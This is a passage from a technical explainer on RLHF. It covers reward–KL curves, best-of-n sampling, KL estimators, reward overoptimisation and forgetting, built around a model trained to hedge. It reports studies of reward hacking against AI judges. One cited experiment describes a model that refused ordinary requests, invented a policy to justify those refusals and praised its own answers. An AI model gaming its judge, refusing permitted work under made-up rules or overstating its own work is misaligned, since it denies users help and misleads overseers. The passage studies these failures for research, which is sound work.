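The hedging model could have the same problem. If training damaged its knowledge of medicine, it might hedge on more medical questions because it knew less, and its adoption rate would rise. To check, the developer can ask both models to answer without hedging, keep the questions that both consistently get right, and then compare how often each model hedges on those questions when asked normally. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain a difference between the models on those questions. For the remaining questions, the unhedged control copy described earlier would help if it lost about as much knowledge as the hedging model.

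## Plotting reward against KL divergence

As well as running a regression suite, developers often plot reward against KL divergence to see how much training raised the reward and how far it moved the model. Each point on a reward–KL curve represents one trained model, with its average reward on the vertical axis and its reverse KL from the reference model π0 on the horizontal axis. If two models have the same average reward, the one further to the left has moved less from π0.

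Later sections examine whether a smaller change means less damage and whether a higher reward means better behaviour. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every prompt has thin evidence, and that the reward is 1 if the judge classifies the response as hedging and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the adoption rate. As before, π0 hedges 10% of the time, and for now we assume that this rate is the same for every prompt.

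### The best possible curve

At each KL divergence there is a highest average reward that any model could reach. To find it, we can start from the standard training objective, which is the average reward minus β times the reverse KL. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the model that maximises this objective. The derivation uses a distribution that favours responses with high rewards:

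$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π\*/π0) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective for a single prompt gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

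The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. π\* multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales, so two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities.

Each value of β gives one point, and varying β traces the curve. No model can lie above the curve, because it would then have a higher reward than π\* at the same KL divergence, and so would score higher on the objective that π\* maximises.

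With a yes/no reward, the optimum multiplies the odds of hedging by e^(1/β). At β = 0.25 the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 6 to 1 and raises the adoption rate from 10% to 86%. The table gives this and other points on the curve, with the forward KL for each.

| β | Adoption rate | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
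| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 | 6.70 |

The slope of the curve at any point equals β, so each further nat of KL divergence adds less reward as β falls. At β = 0.25, another 0.1 nats adds about 2.5 percentage points of adoption, while at β = 0.1 it adds at most one.

A developer can also work backwards from a target. The smallest reverse KL at which a model can hedge with probability q is

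$$q\ln\frac{q}{0.1}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.9}$$

For q = 95%, this is 1.99 nats, so a reported adoption rate of 95% at 1 nat from this reference must involve a measurement error.

The calculation has to be done prompt by prompt. Suppose π0 hedges 1% of the time on half the prompts and 19% on the other half, which is still 10% overall. At β = 0.25, the optimum hedges 36% of the time on the first half and 93% on the second, for an overall rate of 64% at an average divergence of 1.14 nats. A developer who used only the overall rate of 10% would wrongly conclude that 74% was possible at that divergence.

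### Why trained models fall below the curve

Suppose a training run produces a model that hedges in 86% of its responses to each prompt but is 6 nats from π0. The change in how often it hedges accounts for 1.58 of those nats. The other 4.4 come from changes within the hedged and unhedged responses, such as longer answers or new stock phrases. These changes earned no reward.

Training can cause changes the developer didn't ask for in several ways. It changes parameters that affect every response, so making one phrase more likely can alter others. The developer estimates each update from a limited sample, and errors in the estimate can push the model in directions the reward doesn't favour. If another model wrote the training examples, the adapted model may pick up that model's style along with its hedging. These changes aren't necessarily harmful, but the developer should examine them.

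A model close to the curve has little room for such changes. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) that a model's KL divergence from the optimum is at most ε/β if its reverse KL is no greater than the optimum's and its reward is within ε of the optimum's. At β = 0.25, a model within one percentage point of the optimum's adoption rate is therefore within 0.04 nats of the optimum. This bound applies only to the prompts used for the plot.

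Sampling error can put a measured point slightly above the curve. A point far above it usually means the developer used different prompts or a different judge for the model than for the curve.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling raises the reward without any training. The reference model writes n responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If several tie, the system can pick one at random. Selection changes how likely the user is to see each response, so the system as a whole has a KL divergence from π0 and can go on the same plot as trained models.

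With n = 16, the chance that none of the responses hedges is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so the adoption rate is about 81%. Many papers calculate the divergence as

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 1.84 nats. But working it out directly from the adoption rates, 10% before selection and 81% after, gives 1.42 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula is an upper bound. π0's responses can be laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, from lowest to highest reward, with each response taking up a length equal to its probability. Sampling from π0 is then equivalent to choosing a random point on the line, and best-of-n is equivalent to choosing n random points and keeping the one furthest to the right. The distribution of that point's position has a KL divergence of exactly log n − (n − 1)/n from that of a single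 random point. Many positions correspond to the same response, and grouping the positions by response can only reduce the divergence.

In the hedging example, the hedged responses fill the last tenth of the line. The formula treats a point at 0.99 as more extreme than a point at 0.91, although both are hedged responses with the same reward and ties are broken at random. The error grows with n. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.6 nats, but the true divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, which is the divergence from hedging every time. Beirami and colleagues give a simpler example with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence stays below 0.69 nats for any n.

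When every response has a different reward, the formula is accurate if repeats are unlikely. If no response has a probability above δ, it is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is small for long responses because any particular one is extremely improbable. A yes/no judge gives many responses the same reward, so this bound doesn't apply, and the formula remains too high however improbable the individual responses are. The improved estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose doesn't fix this, because it depends on π0's probability for the selected response and gives almost the same answer as the formula when that probability is tiny. With a yes/no reward and random tie-breaking, it is better to calculate the divergence from the two adoption rates on each prompt.

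The choice affects how good best-of-n looks. In this example, best-of-n changes only how often the system hedges, so it lies exactly on the best possible curve, with 81% adoption at 1.42 nats. The formula would place it at 1.84 nats, where the best possible rate is 92%, so best-of-n would look about ten points worse than optimal.

With more finely graded rewards, best-of-n is usually close to the optimum but doesn't match it. Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and the optimum become equivalent as responses get longer, if each token is independent of the others and the reward is a sum over tokens. In real text, tokens depend heavily on one another. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with rewards that depend only on neighbouring parts of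 the text. Rewards for hedging may not meet this condition on rewards, since whether an answer expresses enough doubt can depend on the whole answer.

The main drawback is that best-of-n needs a very large number of responses to move far from π0. By the formula, moving 10 nats would take about 60,000 responses to every prompt. Best-of-n is therefore most useful as a benchmark for training. If best-of-16 gets a higher reward than a trained model at the same KL divergence, some of the changes made in training were unnecessary.

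### Estimating the limit before training

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact expression for the reward that the optimum gains over π0:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\big]$$

The proof uses the rearranged equation from earlier, r = β log(π\*/π0) + β log Z. Averaging it over responses from π\* gives β times the reverse KL, plus β log Z. Averaging it over responses from π0 gives minus β times the forward KL, plus β log Z. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels β log Z and leaves β times the sum of the two KL divergences.

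In the hedging example with β = 0.25, the two divergences are 1.58 and 1.45 nats. Multiplying their sum by 0.25 gives 0.76, which matches the rise from 10% to 86%. The equation holds only for the optimum, so a developer can't use it to work out how much reward an ordinary trained model should have gained.

Earlier researchers had observed that reward rises roughly with the square root of the reverse KL, and others had proved an upper bound of that form. The bound can be loose. For a reward between 0 and 1, it allows a gain of up to 89 percentage points at 1.58 nats, but no model can gain more than 76 in this example.

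The more practical result is that a developer can estimate the best curve using only responses from π0. The optimum is a reweighted version of π0, so there is no need to train it. The developer samples many responses to each prompt, scores them, and gives each one a weight of e^(r/β). The weighted average of the rewards estimates the optimum's reward, and dividing that by β and subtracting log Z gives its reverse KL. (Z is the average of the weights.)

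Suppose π0 writes 1,000 responses to a prompt and 100 of them are hedged. At β = 0.25, each hedged response gets a weight of 54.6 and each unhedged one a weight of 1. The hedged responses have a combined weight of 5,460 out of 6,360, or 86%. The average weight, Z, is 6.36, so the estimated divergence is 0.86/0.25 − log 6.36, or about 1.58 nats. The developer can repeat this calculation for other values of β without sampling again.

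Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β required more because a few high-reward responses then dominate the average. Rare behaviour also requires more responses. If π0 hedges in one of every 1,000 responses on average, a sample of 1,000 will contain no hedges more than a third of the time. Reweighting a sample of m responses also can't produce an estimated divergence above log m, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 9.2 for 10,000. A developer therefore can't realistically use this method to extend the curve to a model 20 nats from π0.

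The researchers used their method to test best-of-n and two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and one with 7 billion to respond safely to prompts meant to elicit harmful responses. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every divergence they measured. PPO and GRPO were far below it, even though the researchers searched many training settings and reported each algorithm's best run. This suggests that much of the divergence produced by ordinary reinforcement learning earns no reward, but the researchers tested only two tasks and two fairly small models, so their results don't show how large the gap is elsewhere. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to answer users, since best-of-n has to generate n responses to each question, while a trained model generates one.

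### Measuring the curve for trained models

To plot real models, the developer uses the same set of held-out prompts for every model. Prompts with thin evidence and prompts with solid evidence should have separate plots, because the reward means something different for each group. The points can come from runs with different values of β or from checkpoints saved during one run. These two methods can produce different curves, so the developer should label the plot with the method used.

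Next, the developer samples several responses to each prompt from π. The KL calculation must use probabilities from the same distribution the responses were sampled from. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that with tokens from any other source, its estimator no longer measures KL in either direction. The easiest way to make the distributions match is to sample at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens. If users will get responses sampled at a lower temperature, the developer can sample at that temperature instead, but must also use it to compute both models' probabilities.

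Both models then score the same responses, and the developer takes the difference in log-probability for each one, excluding the prompt. Comparing π0 with itself is a quick test of the code, since the result should be zero. The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* says that a very large KL during training usually indicates a bug or a broken model, so it helps to read some responses before plotting an extreme point.

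#### Choosing an estimator

Averaging these differences gives an unbiased estimate of reverse KL, but individual differences can be negative and the average can be noisy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares this estimator, k₁, with two alternatives. Writing ρ for π0's probability of a response divided by π's, they are

$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

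Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k₁ was 20 times the true value, while those of k₂ and k₃ were 1.4 times the true value. At 0.5 nats, k₂ was 25% too high on average, while k₃ was still unbiased and slightly less noisy than k₁. Schulman concluded that k₃ seemed strictly better than k₂, and k₃ is now common in reinforcement learning software.

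For whole responses from a model that has changed a lot, k₃ can be much worse than k₁. In the earlier example, π hedges 99% of the time and π0 10%, and the true divergence is 2.22 nats. On a hedged response k₃ is 1.39, but on an unhedged one it is 84.5, because π0 is 90 times as likely as π to write it. The average is right only if the sample has the right share of unhedged responses. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and k₃ then gives 1.39 nats, while k₁ gives 2.29, which is much closer to the true value.

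Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same weakness when they tested a real model. They used DPO to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews, then used 512 prompts to estimate how far it had moved. With one response per prompt, k₁ averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k₃ averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k₃'s low average to numerical instability, though it would also be low if the sample had too few of the rare responses with huge values of ρ.

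Their own method does better than both. The divergence for a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also proves. The developer can therefore use the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary to calculate the exact divergence at each position in a sampled response, then add up the results. Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao–Blackwellisation. The estimate is unbiased, can't be negative and is never noisier than k₁. In the film-review experiment its standard deviation was 0.11, so it needed about half as many responses as k₁ for the same precision.

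This is the best choice for a developer with full access to both models. An outsider who can see only the probabilities of the chosen tokens can use k₁ with more responses. Either way, every model on the plot should have the same estimator.

A developer can train with one estimator and measure the finished models with another. The best estimator for measurement may not be the best for training, which also requires the gradient of the penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found that an estimator's effect on training depends on whether it goes into the reward or the loss, and that some combinations give biased gradients and unstable runs. Amini and colleagues got more stable training from their method, but *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports no measurable benefit from that method in a different kind of training.

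#### Repeating runs and reporting the result

Establishing the shape of a curve takes more than one run at each value of β. When Amini and colleagues repeated a reinforcement-learning run five times with k₁ in the penalty, both the reward and the KL divergence varied widely. With only one run at each value, a bump in the curve could be due to chance.

Plotting every run as its own point is better than averaging the runs at each setting, because the average of points on a concave curve falls below the curve. For example, suppose one optimal model has 23% adoption at 0.07 nats and another has almost 100% at 2.30 nats. Their average is 62% at 1.19 nats, but the best possible rate at that divergence is 75%, so averaging would make two optimal models look inefficient. As with adoption rates, the error bars should reflect the number of prompts and not just the number of responses.

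The horizontal axis should show KL divergence in nats per response, because the judge gives one reward per response and the theoretical limit is also per response. The developer should also report nats per token and the average response length. If training doubles the length of responses and the divergence per response stays at 8 nats, the divergence per token halves, even though the model has moved just as far from π0.

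## When reward rises but the behaviour does not improve

A reward–KL curve can look good while the behaviour gets worse, because its reward axis shows only the score that training optimises. In overoptimisation, this score, the proxy reward, keeps rising with KL divergence, while an independent measure of the behaviour rises and then falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

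The hedging model's reward would rise without its behaviour improving if the judge rewarded hedging phrases without checking the evidence. Suppose half the prompts have thin evidence and half have solid evidence, and π0 hedges on 30% of the thin-evidence prompts and 5% of the solid-evidence ones, rather than equally often on both as in earlier examples. The judge gives a reward of 1 to any response with a hedging phrase and 0 to any other. As in the previous section, the optimal model for each β multiplies the odds of hedging by e^(1/β), now on both kinds of prompt.

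| Model | Reverse KL (nats) | Reward | Hedges, thin evidence | Hedges, solid evidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 18% | 30% | 5% | 25 |
| β = 1 | 0.08 | 33% | 54% | 13% | 41 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.37 | 52% | 76% | 28% | 48 |
| β = 0.25 | 1.33 | 85% | 96% | 74% | 22 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.09 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0 |

The gap between the two hedging rates, the earlier test for over-application, grows at first, then shrinks as the thin-evidence rate nears its maximum and the solid-evidence rate keeps rising towards it. At a divergence of 1.33 nats, the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt less well than π0 did, although its reward is nearly five times as high. All of these models lie on the best possible reward–KL curve, so efficient training doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Keeping the divergence small doesn't prevent it either, because the decline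 begins before the divergence reaches half a nat.

### The gold reward model experiments

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

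If d is the square root of the reverse KL, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward declined less.

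With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula becomes d − 0.2d². Its slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2.5, so the gold reward peaks at d² = 6.25 nats with a gain of 1.25. The gain is 0.8 at 1 nat, falls back to 0.8 at 16 nats, and reaches zero at 25 nats. By the usual formula for best-of-n KL divergence, reaching the peak would take about 1,400 responses per prompt, so a system that picks from 16 responses would stop well short of it.

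The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the same α and β, that peak would be at nearly 3,000 nats, so coefficients fitted to one method can't be used for the other.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by fitting different curves to their data rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for models that training has barely changed.

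### Different methods and KL penalties

In these experiments, reinforcement learning peaked and then declined at much higher KL divergence than best-of-n. KL divergence grows roughly with log n in best-of-n, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. A rule such as "stop at 6 nats" that works for best-of-n might end a reinforcement learning run long before its best point. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

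Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty affected the gold reward in much the same way as stopping training early. A training method can therefore move closer to the best possible curve in the previous section without improving the behaviour. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

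Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the preference pairs. A KL penalty could stop the decline, but only at a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced the gold reward. They did better by training five proxies with different random seeds and using the lowest of the five scores, or by subtracting a penalty when the scores disagreed. A KL weight of 0.01 was then enough. A developer could try the same with several AI judges, but taking the lowest score helps only if at least one judge does not reward empty hedging phrases, and copies of one model reading the same principle may well all reward them.

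### Preference training without a reward model

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They varied the strength of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

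The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted this pattern well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results are no reason to prefer the formula. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model's win rate fell almost immediately, while the largest model's showed little or no decline with IPO.

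For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ranking preferred responses above rejected ones had little or no correlation with its win rate, so this accuracy would have been a poor way to find the peak win rate.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In the cases so far, the gold reward fell after the model had moved some distance from π0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a model can earn an extremely high proxy reward while staying almost identical to π0. The paper treats the proxy reward as the response's true usefulness plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

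For example, suppose the chance that π0 writes a response with an error above x is 1/x². An error above 1,000 then has a chance of one in a million. A model that raises this chance to 1% and otherwise behaves like π0 gains about 10 or more in average reward, but its reverse KL is only 0.08 nats. If the model instead raises the chance of an error above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, it gains as much with a reverse KL of only 0.00015 nats. Aiming for even more extreme errors can bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The model is no more useful than π0, because nearly all its responses are the same as before.

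This can't happen when the errors are light-tailed, because the gain in reward must shrink to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty enough makes the optimal model arbitrarily useful.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The rewards looked light-tailed, although Starling's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling scores very highly. Using the best example in 1% of responses would have taken about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and future reward models may differ. The theorem also shows only that such a model exists, and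 Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both reward and divergence.

A judge that scores responses from 0 to 1 can't make extreme errors, so this failure can't occur. Ordinary overoptimisation still can, as the hedging table shows. The judge's errors there depend on the quality of the response, because they occur exactly when the model hedges despite solid evidence.

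### Tests with AI judges and rubrics

More recent experiments use AI judges, often with a rubric that lists criteria for each prompt. Most plot scores against training steps instead of KL divergence, so they can test whether scores rise and then fall, but not whether Gao and colleagues' formulas hold.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model on a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

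The size of the gap between two judges' scores proves little, because one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. A judge whose errors change as the model changes could cause this, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the responses, which had turned into templates of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4, based on one run per setting.

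*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the hedging example. The researchers added a bonus to an AI judge's score whenever a response had a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. After training with the bonus for certain words, Qwen3-4B scored 27.3 on an instruction-following test, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a bonus.

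The model generally began exploiting a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. Good answers to questions with little evidence contain hedging phrases, so the hedging model might start exploiting those phrases early.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, treats hedging as a way to exploit a judge. A model can avoid errors by writing "possibly" or "might be" about things that are plain in the image, so the method reduces the reward when a caption has more of these phrases than a set allowance. The hedging model's developer could use this idea, but a limit on phrases would also penalise an answer that expressed several justified doubts.

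#### Whether a better judge solves the problem

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak training judge with a strong one, using a panel of three leading models as the independent measure. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, and the panel's score kept rising with the training reward.

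The strong judge's apparent success depended on the panel using the same rubric. The panel's three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little of it penalised errors. This may explain the result, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by changing the rubrics. A principle that rewards expressions of doubt has the same bias unless it also penalises needless ones.

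*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and smaller judges trained to imitate it. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, every model's gold score had fallen by the end of training. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither a KL penalty nor rubrics prevented it.

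When models were trained with judges that had learned to reason as the gold judge did, their gold scores kept rising. But the researchers read 100 responses from one of the models and found that it was refusing ordinary requests, inventing a policy to justify the refusals and praising its own answers. These tactics also earned high ratings from GPT-4.1, which preferred that model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The training reward, the gold score and GPT-4.1's ratings were all misleading in this case.

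With weaker judges, the independent score still falls while the training reward keeps rising. Stronger judges can delay or prevent this fall, but the independent score may then miss the same faults as the training reward.

### Plotting adoption beside reward

Developers should plot a separately built measure of adoption beside the training reward for every checkpoint. For the hedging model, a good measure is how much more often it hedges when the evidence is thin than when it is solid, tested on held-out pairs of prompts and scored by an independent judge with its own rubric.

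With 200 prompts of each kind, the 95% interval around a gap of 48 points extends about nine points either way, so a small dip at one checkpoint may be noise. If the reward climbs over several checkpoints while the gap stays flat or shrinks, the model is probably exploiting the judge. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) uses the term overclaim for the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the independent judge rejects. Plotting overclaim also helps because, unlike an average score, it can be traced to particular criteria.

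The developer should also have people label some of the responses with the highest training reward. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's accuracy on the best responses matters more than its average accuracy, since training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest. The developer should keep these labels separate from the random sample used to correct the adoption rate, because including them would bias that rate. Reading even twenty responses per checkpoint would probably have exposed the invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which did not show up in any score.

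## Experiments on whether KL divergence predicts capability loss

Developers who try to keep KL divergence small usually assume that a model which moves further from π0 loses more of its other abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this assumption in *RL's Razor* and claim that forward KL, measured only on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets on other tasks. If this held generally, the developer of the hedging model could estimate its losses in coding or translation without testing either.

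### Three language tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on each of three tasks: maths problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. They varied the training settings and used either supervised fine-tuning or the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. DeepSeek R1 wrote the fine-tuning answers for maths, and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry. The researchers measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval (programming).

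They then compared the best models from each method at the same level of new-task accuracy. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no change on the six benchmarks. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, and in maths even small gains came with sharp drops on the benchmarks. The trade-off was the same when they fine-tuned larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the chemistry questions.

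### An image task run to convergence

Training language models to convergence hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so the researchers looked for a predictor of forgetting in a much smaller network. They pretrained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. In the new task, any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so for an image of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

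Each training method produced about 500 models, including checkpoints saved partway through a run. The researchers fitted a separate quadratic curve relating forgetting to each of several measures of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
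| Change in parameters (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The R² of 0.96 probably overstates the evidence, because many of the points are checkpoints from the same run, and longer training can increase both KL divergence and forgetting. Comparing two sets of fine-tuning labels gives more convincing evidence. One set labelled every even digit 0, while the other used both 0 and 4. Forgetting had the same relationship to forward KL with both sets, even though they produced different trade-offs between learning and forgetting.

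For the language models, a quadratic curve had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, noting that the errors around the curve average zero. But this is true of any ordinary least-squares curve with a constant term, so it doesn't rule out other causes. The figures in the table come only from the image task, where reverse KL did nearly as well as forward KL, so they give a developer little reason to prefer forward KL for a language model.

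### Oracle labels

The image task has many perfect solutions at different distances from π0. Suppose π0 gives each of the five even labels a probability of 20% for an even digit. A model that keeps these probabilities is perfectly accurate on even digits, and its forward and reverse KL from π0 are both zero. A model that always answers 0 for even digits is just as accurate, but its reverse KL is log 5, or about 1.6 nats, and its forward KL grows without limit as the probabilities of the other four labels approach zero.

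Shenfeld and colleagues used this to test whether staying close to π0 reduces forgetting. For each image, they calculated which distribution over only the correct labels was closest to π0, and sampled fine-tuning labels from it. The network trained on these "oracle" labels forgot less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning. In another experiment, a network fine-tuned on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning-trained network matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its labels are close enough to what the model already does.

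The oracle experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers deliberately changed how far the network had to move. But labels closer to π0's outputs probably also require smaller changes inside the network, so the experiment doesn't show that KL divergence itself controls forgetting.

The developer of the hedging model faces a similar choice, because an answer can express doubt in many ways. Starting every hedge in the training data with the same stock phrase would be like labelling every even digit 0.

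### Why reinforcement learning finds nearby solutions

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning that the model trains on responses it has just written. It can also learn from wrong responses by making them less probable. To find out which property reduces forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. An on-policy method that learned only from correct responses behaved much like GRPO. A method that also used wrong responses, but took none of its responses from the model being trained, behaved much like ordinary fine-tuning. Training on the model's own current responses therefore seems to be what reduces forgetting.

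A short calculation shows why this keeps a model close to π0. Let S be the set of successful responses to a prompt. For any model q that always succeeds,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|S)\big)-\log\pi_0(S)$$

where π0(·|S) is the distribution left after discarding π0's failures and rescaling the rest. The last term doesn't depend on q, so the closest successful model is exactly this rescaled version of π0. Reinforcement learning with a yes/no reward repeatedly moves the model towards its own successful responses, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it ends at the closest successful model.

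One of the proof's conditions concerns the set of distributions the model can represent, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet it. The proof is also about reverse KL, whereas forward KL predicted forgetting better. This mismatch wouldn't matter for a model that could represent any distribution, since both directions would then favour the same solution, but it might matter for a real network.

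*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that on-policy training reduces forgetting. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions raised its score on that task by 25.2 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 27.8. GRPO raised the score by 18.4 points and lowered the average by only 3.4. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

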